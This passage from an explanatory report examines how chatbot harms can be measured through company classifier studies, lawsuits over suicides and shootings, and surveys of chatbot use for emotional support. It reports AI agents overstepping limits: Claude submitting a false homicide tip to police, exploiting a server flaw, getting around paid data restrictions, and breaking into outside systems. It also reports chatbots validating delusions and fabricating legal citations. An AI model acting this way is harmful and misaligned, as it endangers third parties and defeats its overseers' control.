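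The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe problem. The other 10% or so never reached the stronger model, so it couldn't correct those mistakes.

Some of the errors are easy to understand. When looking for users who treated Claude as a master, the system flagged conversations in which users demanded that Claude call *them* master. One group of flagged conversations also included 15 to 20 cases in which computer code or the chatbot's replies contained comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Sharma and colleagues warn that their results give a broad picture rather than a precise estimate.

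The overall rate also depends heavily on what else people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of the conversations, and in roughly 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. If programmers doubled their use of Claude and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall, even though people asking about their relationships would be no safer. Reporting a separate rate for each subject avoids this problem.

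### Potential harm and actual harm

A conversation can have the potential for severe harm without causing any. For example, Claude may tell a user that the neighbours are running a surveillance operation, and the user may dismiss the claim. To find conversations that had actual effects, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs in the text that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, or regretted an action that Claude had scripted.

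The first kind, "actualized" reality distortion, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements based on beliefs that Claude had endorsed. The second kind appeared in 0.018%. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers searched for actual distortion in moderate conversations as well as severe ones, and there are far more moderate ones. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 gives 63%, but this is not the share of severe conversations that did real damage.

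Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual distortion as a likely lower bound, since users may act on bad advice and never return to mention it. They could examine only one conversation at a time, so if a user complained about the consequences in a new chat, that chat might be counted as a separate case or missed entirely. False positives, however, raise the estimate. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for actual reality distortion, but this accounts only for sampling error. A classifier with a specificity of 99.95% would flag about 0.05% of conversations even if none of them were true cases. Clio also cannot check whether a user who writes that she has left her husband has done so.

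### A rising trend among people who press a button

The study's most alarming result is that disempowerment potential seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. This result is also the least secure, because it comes from different data from the other results. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers could not use them to study the past year. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer.

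People who rate a chatbot are not typical users, and their reasons for rating it can change. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, 6,000 of them because Claude made a basic error, and 300 of the other 4,000 have disempowerment potential. The rate of disempowerment potential among rated conversations is 3%. If a better model then reduces the ratings prompted by basic errors to 2,000, the same 300 conversations are out of 6,000, and the rate rises to 5% only because the model makes fewer basic errors.

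Sharma and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened gradually over several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to either model.

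Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average only where users had come to regret their actions. Complaints are therefore a poor place for a company to look for delusions. Brooks, for example, might well have clicked thumbs up throughout most of May 2025.

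### What a company knows and what it tells

Police say 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but had not told the police. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian.

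British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it. According to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits, and the province's premier blamed OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation for them.

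The flag shows that OpenAI's system detected the conversations, but not that the attack was predictable. Outsiders could judge that only if they knew how many other accounts the company had flagged for similar talk and what those users went on to do. If the company had flagged 10,000 accounts and one user attacked somebody, reporting every account would have sent police after 9,999 people who posed no danger. This might justify caution about calling the police, but a company could still publish how many such accounts it flags and how many it reports.

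Even a company that wants to disclose an incident must first find it. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent, used a form on a Philadelphia police website to offer information about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description", although the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had told it not to submit anything destructive but hadn't forbidden submitting forms.

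Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks after Claude had submitted it through a website. The company told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. Police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police had not known about the tip, but then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. This is unusually good evidence because two organisations' separate records of the event match.

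Outsiders can check much less of the rest. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company judges that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers can't check that judgment unless an affected organisation speaks up. Because the cases come from Anthropic's tests and internal work, they show that an agent can do these things to real websites, but not how often customers' agents do them.

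A month earlier, Anthropic had shown that a search can miss an incident even when no classifier makes a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude broke into outside systems after a misconfiguration connected it to the real internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, staff found transcripts that the search had left out, including one with a fourth incident from January.

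Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The company published this result on 9 September and found the false police tip 19 days later. Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than a break-in, so the two findings are consistent, but they show how much a finding of "no other cases" depends on what counts as a case.

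### Proof that outsiders could accept

Despite these problems, company data is far larger in scale than any other source. The Danish search of psychiatric records found only 38 possible cases, while Sharma and colleagues found over a thousand severe conversations in one week, without waiting for anyone to complain, recover or become ill enough to need a psychiatrist. Unlike a hospital or newspaper, a company can also run the same classifier on two versions of its chatbot and compare the results, or randomly assign users to the versions.

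Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who examined Brooks's log, thinks the public shouldn't rely on the company's word for the results. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of his essay in The New York Times, he argues that OpenAI must show it can manage today's simpler risks if it wants to build far more powerful technology. He considers mental health a fair test because the harms are "visible and measurable", unlike future dangers such as AI systems that deceive people.

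"Measurable" is a little generous, because a classifier with a specificity of 99.93% could produce a figure of 0.07% from false positives alone. But most of the uncertainty comes from missing numbers that OpenAI could publish: the classifier's precision and estimated sensitivity, the rates of bad replies before and after an update, and the number of conversations that people checked by hand. Clinicians whom OpenAI had not chosen could also label a sample without knowing which conversations the classifier had flagged.

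As OpenAI's warnings about its own figures suggest, a rise or fall from one year to the next may reflect changes in its definitions and tools. The company could show how much of a change came from a new classifier by running the old one alongside it for a few months and publishing both results. It would have to plan this in advance, because older conversations may no longer be available. Anthropic's researchers had to use rated conversations for their trend because the ordinary ones from a year earlier were gone.

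Outsiders have checked part of the claim about better replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab found OpenAI's newer model significantly improved in simulated mental health crises. The lab had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study but ran this test itself, which it could do because researchers can send messages to a chatbot and read its replies. They can't check the 0.07% figure this way, because that requires access to other people's conversations.

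## What does litigation reveal that other sources do not?

A court can order an AI company to hand over conversations that outside researchers can't see, along with internal emails, test results and safety flags. This happens during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and data and answer questions. Apart from some regulators, hardly anyone else can force the company to disclose these records.

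The public has seen little of this material so far. Most of what people know about chatbot lawsuits comes from complaints, the filings that begin a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyers usually write the complaint before they have received anything from the company.

### From allegation to verdict

A case that runs its full course produces several kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

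| Material | Why it deserves some trust | What can still be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | Lawyers need some basis for making it | It gives one side's version, which nobody has tested |
| Exhibit, such as a chat excerpt | The other side can compare it with the original | The side that filed it chose where it starts and stops |
| Documents and data from discovery | The company mostly created them for its own use, before anyone sued | They may be incomplete, and outsiders rarely see them |
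| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and the other side's lawyers ask questions | Witnesses forget things and may have a stake in the result |
| Expert report | Experts must explain their methods, and opposing experts can attack them | Each side picks and pays its own experts |
| Finding by a judge or jury | Both sides have presented their evidence | It answers a legal question, which may not be the scientific one |

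The order is not strict. A full chat log from a company's servers is better evidence of what a chatbot wrote than any witness's memory.

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting illustrate the gap between an allegation and a finding. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI's safety team wanted to alert the authorities to the shooter's account, but was overruled by executives in charge of the company's public image, including its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the team. These two versions may be compatible, and OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of its internal decisions. Only emails or testimony from the people involved could show who decided what, because chat logs do not contain that information.

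Complaints dominate news coverage of lawsuits because anyone can usually read them as soon as they are filed, and they tell a complete and often terrible story. The company's answer arrives weeks or months later. Judges usually issue protective orders that limit who may see material from discovery and what they may use it for. Most civil cases end before trial, where the lawyers would have to present their evidence in public.

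### Adam Raine's chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his devices and found his conversations with ChatGPT. In August they sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company.

The parents' lawyers revised the complaint that October. In the opening lines of Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents rely on personal knowledge for "their own acts and experiences" and on "information and belief" for everything else. The second phrase means they believe something they did not witness, and it applies to nearly all of the complaint's claims about OpenAI's motives and decisions.

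The chat excerpts are stronger evidence. In one exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of what he was planning so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and went on, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." OpenAI can check such quotations against its own chat records, so the lawyers would risk being caught if they invented one. But the complaint has an ellipsis in the middle of this reply, and readers can't tell what the lawyers left out.

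Other claims rest on public documents. The lawyers cite a report that OpenAI published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test of single questions and 73.5% on one of longer conversations. This supports the concern that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened as conversations went on, although the second test may have contained harder questions. The lawyers' claim that OpenAI "actively concealed" the danger is an inference.

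The lawyers also allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as many. These counts don't adjust for how much each of them wrote, and chatbots tend to write far more than their users. In Allan Brooks's log, ChatGPT wrote more than 11 words for each of his. If the ratio was similar in Adam's conversations, ChatGPT mentioned suicide less often per word than he did. Messages that gave him the number of a suicide helpline may also have added to ChatGPT's total.

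Another passage describes what happened after OpenAI changed its instructions to ChatGPT in February 2025. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and the number of his messages containing self-harm language rose tenfold. But his overall use had also grown roughly tenfold, so the share of his messages about self-harm may have barely changed. His increased use of ChatGPT could have been a cause of his decline or a symptom of it.

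The most important numbers in the complaint concern what OpenAI knew. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm at the time, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. But anyone with a log can also run OpenAI's public moderation tool on it later, much as Steven Adler ran other OpenAI classifiers on Brooks's log. Flags produced that way would show only that OpenAI's system could have detected the danger, not that it did. OpenAI's internal records would show when the flags were made, and the family can get those records through discovery.

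The complaint also cites OpenAI's statement that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. This figure means very little because such content is rare. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI has estimated, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

### OpenAI's answer and the sealed transcripts

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a "full reading" of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

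In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of [Adam's] chats that require more context", but does not call the quotations false. The objection is reasonable, but the company's count of referrals is also selective. ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help a hundred times over seven months and still given a disastrous reply on the last night. The evidence about his earlier suicidal thoughts also comes from what he typed to ChatGPT, and medical records or people who knew him would be better sources on his history.

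The Washington Post reported 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. This differs from OpenAI's count, but both could be right because OpenAI's includes advice to turn to trusted people as well as to crisis services, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

It is also unclear who did the Post's counting. Free Press Journal writes that the family's lawyers shared Adam's account data with the newspaper, but Currier (2025) quotes the Post as saying that the lawyers "shared analysis of Adam's account". With the data, reporters could check the lawyers' work. With only an analysis, they would have to rely partly on that work. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also worked from portions of the transcripts that the family had provided. These articles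 are therefore not independent of the lawsuit.

OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December 2025, the company wrote that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. The Post reported that month that the full conversations were still not public.

Defendants can also use discovery against plaintiffs. Storyboard18, citing documents obtained by the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. Friends and relatives might know how Adam was doing before he began confiding in ChatGPT, which the chat log can't show. But a grieving family that reads about such a request may decide not to sue, and its case will then not appear in court records.

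### Thirty-three suits before one judge

On 3 February 2026, a California judge combined *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI, including one by Brooks. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases and barred discovery motions until a new judge took charge, although the two sides still had to discuss existing discovery disputes. In the long run, combining the cases could produce more evidence, because lawyers for all the plaintiffs can share the work of reviewing the "terabytes" of data described in their request for coordination.

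The proceeding grew quickly. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) counted about two dozen suits in July, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. It has moved slowly in other ways, as Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

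In December the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI maintains, the strict rules on defective products don't apply, and a court could throw out some of the families' main claims without deciding whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. The same could happen in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If the court agrees that there was no duty, it need not decide whether ChatGPT encouraged him.

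### What the Garcia settlement left unpublished

Before *Raine*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. When the Raines sued, Bloomberg Law reported that the judge in Garcia's case had let most of the family's claims proceed and had rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

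When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. The ruling in *Garcia* therefore added no evidence about why Setzer died, although people often misread such rulings as findings that the chatbot did harm.

In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle her lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google, and the parties did not publish the terms. No jury will weigh the evidence, and outsiders won't hear the two sides' experts question each other's conclusions in court. Anything the companies handed over in confidence stays confidential unless a court releases it. The settlement is weak evidence of whether her claims had merit, because companies settle strong claims to avoid a verdict and weak ones to avoid legal costs and bad publicity.

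*Walters v. OpenAI*, a much smaller case in Georgia, went further by producing testimony about what effect a false output had. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation in 2023 because ChatGPT had made up an embezzlement accusation against him in a response to a journalist. An incident database could reasonably have recorded this as harm to Walters. But the journalist testified that he had not believed the accusation, and Walters acknowledged under oath that he had suffered no actual damages. The chat alone could have proved that the output was false, but not that it had so little effect. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

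The *Walters* file also shows how outsiders can get sealed records opened. A clinic at New York University's law school, which had no part in the dispute, asked the court to unseal records it had sealed in November 2024, and neither side objected. In *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), the judge agreed because nobody had shown that harm to privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. Records in a family's lawsuit over a suicide would be harder to unseal because the privacy interests are much greater.

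### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI has had to produce a far larger set of chats in a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers sued it for using their articles without permission, and they wanted ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

Lawyers obtain such data by requesting it from the company. The company can object that the request is irrelevant, too burdensome or too intrusive, and a judge decides if the two sides can't agree. OpenAI had tens of billions of stored conversations, so the parties agreed on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with names and other identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

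In a letter to the court that month, OpenAI (2025) argued that an earlier copyright case against Anthropic did not support such an order. Anthropic had offered 5 million "prompt-output pairs" without filtering them for relevance, so the judge in that case never had to rule on the question. For research on harm, the difference in format matters more than the difference in number. The OpenAI sample contains whole conversations, while a pair contains only one message and its reply, without the earlier messages that may have influenced that reply.

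Wang refused to reconsider. She also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action, as a December memorandum by OpenAI (2025) shows. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the 20 million conversations.

A random sample of this size is close to what a researcher studying harm would ask for. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a reply that encouraged a delusion, the sample would hold about 2,000 of them, and someone other than OpenAI could count them. But the protective order restricts the logs to the plaintiffs' lawyers and their experts, for use only in the litigation. A psychiatrist can't search them for signs of psychosis, and the Times reporters who analysed Brooks's log can't search them either, although their employer is one of the plaintiffs.

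The sample would have serious gaps even if researchers could use it. It ends in November 2024, before Brooks's conversations about mathematics and before most of Adam Raine's. It also breaks up each person's history. If it includes one stored conversation in 1,000, someone with 200 conversations would have an 18% chance of appearing in it at all, usually with just one of them. A delusion that developed over three weeks and dozens of chats would be almost impossible to follow. Because OpenAI removed the identifying details, nobody could look up what happened to the user afterwards.

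### Who can demand a dead person's chats?

The Raines could read their son's conversations because they had his devices. Suzanne Adams's estate had much less access to the chats that might explain her death, because they were in the account of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. In August 2025 Soelberg killed her and then himself after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. The estate has accused OpenAI of withholding the full log, and had to build much of its case on conversations Soelberg posted online.

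The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over these deaths. First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate joined a suit in federal court about three weeks later. An executor acting for the user has a more natural claim to the chat log than one acting for the victim, but the two estates may not want the same parts made public.

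Most US states have laws on access to dead people's digital accounts. The drafters had email and social media in mind. Under these laws, an executor's right to read private messages depends largely on what the user agreed to while alive. Few people leave instructions about their chatbot history, and courts have rarely had to decide how the laws apply to it.

A judge can order a company to hand over chat logs quickly when the need is urgent. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that she was in danger from her ex-boyfriend, who had been using ChatGPT. A judge told the company to give his chat logs to her lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order came within days even though it overrode the privacy of a living man who was not the person suing. Families of people who have died can wait much longer for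 chat logs.

### Which injuries become lawsuits

Lawyers in US injury cases typically take a share of the money they win, and suing a large technology company is expensive, so an injury has to be severe to be worth their time. Two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, and four of the seven people concerned had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). In the Danish hospital records, by contrast, suicidal thoughts or self-harm were the main problem for only six of 38 patients. Most of the others would probably struggle to find a lawyer to take their case.

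A severe injury leads to a lawsuit only if someone finds a log that connects it to the chatbot and the defendant can pay. OpenAI can pay, but a person harmed by a free model running on a home computer may have nobody worth suing. The same is probably true of many deepfake victims, who often can't identify the program that made the image.

The family must also reach a willing lawyer, and a few firms handle many of the cases. Edelson PC, which represents the Raines, advertises that it acts for more families in AI harm cases than any other firm. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. Investigators there examined the boy's devices, but the family told Focal News that they heard nothing for three months. Habib then reached American lawyers, who filed his suit in October. It is the first of the 33 suits to come from the Middle East, and the family's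 difficulty in bringing it suggests one reason there aren't more from the region.

With so few firms involved, similar complaints are not independent evidence of a pattern. The lawyers who asked to combine the California cases were from different firms than those behind the *Raine* complaint, but they listed ChatGPT's harmful features in almost exactly the same words, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that they shared counsel and that their complaints contained large identical passages.

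The number of lawsuits is an even worse measure of harm than the number of news stories. Editors at the AI Incident Database merge reports of the same event, but courts count every suit. The deaths of Adams and Soelberg led to two suits. Michigan Public reported that families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven on a single day in April 2026, and witnesses later filed dozens more. The California proceeding grew from 12 suits to 33 in ten months, but that growth reflects how quickly lawyers filed or added cases, and some of the injuries date from 2025.

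Lawsuits bring in some cases that other sources tend to miss. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. A hospital would record the embolism, but its staff might have no reason to ask why he had delayed.

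### Citations that a judge can check

Fabricated citations are the AI error that courts document best. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them. The judge asked about one of them at the appeals court that had supposedly issued it, and the clerk there confirmed that no such case existed. The judge fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000 and explained what had happened in a public ruling.

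Few of the usual obstacles to discovering an error apply to false citations in court filings. The false text is in the court file, and anyone can check whether a cited decision exists. The opposing side has a strong reason to look, and the judge can question the lawyer directly. Nobody has to be seriously injured or hire a new lawyer for the error to be discovered. AI's role is sometimes less certain than the error, because a lawyer may deny having used a chatbot and leave the judge to infer it.

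Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it listed more than 700 decisions from around the world, most of them from that year, and it has kept growing in 2026.

Charlotin's count misses fabricated citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them, or that a judge ignored. It also misses rulings that never appear online. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and people representing themselves now draft with AI, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. More judges and opposing lawyers also check citations than in 2023, which would raise the count even if the error rate stayed the same.

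An entry also does not prove that the false citation caused anyone to lose a case. In *Mata*, for example, the judge dismissed the passenger's claim because he had brought it too late under the treaty on international flights.

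## What can surveys measure?

Surveys can sample from the whole population, including people who use chatbots without trouble and people who were harmed but never told a doctor, lawyer or reporter. News stories, hospital notes and lawsuits usually cover only cases where something went wrong. Researchers can therefore use surveys to estimate what share of people are harmed, and they don't need a company's permission to do so. But the results depend on what people remember, notice about themselves and are willing to admit.

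### Three ways to find respondents

For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a defined population, so they can generalise the results to that population with known error. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, keeps a panel of adults recruited this way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 panel members from 17 to 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points.

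Pew's overall response rate was only 3%, lower than the 6.3% in the American Psychological Association's survey of psychologists. Pew gets this figure by multiplying four rates: 12% of households or people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those it invited agreed to join, 40% of those were still active, and 87% of the members it contacted in February answered. Most people dropped out before Pew asked them anything about chatbots, so their experiences with AI probably had little to do with why they left. Pew weights the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age and region, but this can't correct for traits that nobody measured, for example if lonely people tend to avoid panels.

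People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, often for small rewards. These panels are cheap and fast, but nobody knows how their members differ from everyone else, and some members click through the questions as quickly as they can. In a 2022 experiment, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes.

Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) is based on a survey by Harris, a polling firm that usually works with opt-in panels. Surveys using probability samples give much lower figures. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice. Gallup found in late 2025 that 25% had used AI for health information or advice, and KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found 32%. The type of panel may not be the main reason for the gap, because "AI tools"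 could include the AI summaries above search results, which 60% of adults told Pew they read.

The third method is an open form that anyone can fill in. Safer Socials' *AI Chatbots Survey* begins by asking whether the reader or someone they care for has been "negatively impacted by an AI chatbot", and invites them to "help us hold Big Tech to account". Someone who has had no trouble with chatbots has little reason to continue. If 95% of the people who complete such a form report harm, that figure applies only to the people who chose to complete it, not to chatbot users in general.

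Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, began by messaging about 25 people who had posted on Reddit about experiences like those of someone he knew. About ten replied, and Michigan Public quotes him as saying that six of the replies involved deaths or hospitalisations. The replies were good reason to keep looking, but they can't be used to estimate how often chatbot use ends in death or hospitalisation.

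### How many people turn to chatbots for support?

Surveys work best for common behaviour that people recognise and don't mind admitting. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick et al., 2025) reports what it describes as the first nationally representative survey of young Americans on the subject. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor et al., 2026) reports another, conducted in November 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson et al., 2026) reports a Pew survey that included a similar question. The table compares their results with Pew and KFF results for adults.

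| Sample | Dates | Use in question | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,058 people aged 12–21 | February–March 2025 | Advice or help when "sad, angry, or nervous" | 13.1% |
| 1,009 people aged 12–21 | November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| 1,458 people aged 13–17 (Pew) | September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| 5,119 adults (Pew) | February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
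| 1,343 adults (KFF) | February–March 2026 | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |

KFF's figure for adults is higher than Pew's, although KFF asked only about the past year. "Mental health information" could include looking up ADHD symptoms, which few people would call emotional support. WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings* attributes the lack of solid estimates largely to the absence of a clear definition of psychological support.

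The averages also hide large differences between groups. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults (Medical Economics, 2026). Uninsured people are also less likely to see a doctor, so clinical records may miss many of the people who rely on chatbots most.

The apparent growth between the two surveys of people aged 12 to 21 may partly reflect changes in how they were done. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a rise of more than 40% over the past year, but the November question added the word "stressed", and the researchers drew the two samples from different panels. A student who had asked ChatGPT for help with exam stress might have answered no in March and yes in November.

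The frequency figures give another reason for caution. In early 2025, 65.5% of users sought such advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in November. Multiplying these figures by the share of young people who used chatbots this way at all gives the share of all young people who sought advice at least monthly, which was 8.6% in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. Regular use had barely changed, and the whole increase came from people who sought advice less than once a month. Many more young people may have started to try it, or the second survey's broader question may have picked up occasional users whom the first missed. The first survey's frequency figures come from only about 110 users, so regular use may also have risen or fallen modestly.

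### Questions about use and questions about harm

Most of these surveys measure exposure, which isn't necessarily harmful, since a person who gets emotional support from a chatbot may be better off for it. Pew's February survey also asked the 2,605 chatbot users in its sample whether using chatbots helped or hurt various parts of their lives. For relationships with other people, 15% said it hurt, including 6% who chose "hurts a lot", and 13% said it helped. For happiness, 9% said it hurt and 16% said it helped.

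This is some of the best evidence on how many adults think chatbots have hurt them, but the answers are hard to interpret. "Hurts a lot" might refer to a divorce or to a partner who complains about screen time. Respondents also have to judge for themselves what caused their problems. Someone whose marriage was already failing may blame the chatbot. People can also miss harm, and someone who has dropped all their friends for a chatbot may sincerely say it helps.

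Questions about bad experiences can be even broader. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. Of those who used AI companions, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something the bot said or did, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The survey counted ChatGPT as a companion if teenagers used it like one. The 34% could include teenagers who were uncomfortable with a clumsy joke as well as those who were uncomfortable with a sexual remark.

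Surveys are more precise when they ask what people did. Gallup estimates that about 14 million US adults have skipped a visit to a health provider after using AI. But some of them had colds that cleared up, and others may have put off urgent care, as the Florida pastor suing OpenAI alleges he did. To tell these cases apart, a survey would have to ask what happened next.

Ratings of helpfulness don't measure safety either. In the November survey, 92% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot found the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that the high figure may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

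Opinion polls are the easiest surveys to misread. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness and 19% said the opposite. These respondents were judging the effect on other people, and many presumably don't use chatbots.

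### Asking patients at a German clinic

General surveys include few people who are seriously unwell. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed first-time visitors to a psychotherapy clinic at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, from October 2025 to March 2026. They recruited patients consecutively rather than selecting people with striking stories. Of 1,048 patients, 812 answered whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health, and 245 of those (30%) said they had.

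The 30% is more than a hundred times the share of Danish psychiatric patients whose notes contained the researchers' search terms. The patients and dates differ, but the gap suggests that clinicians miss most chatbot use unless they ask about it.

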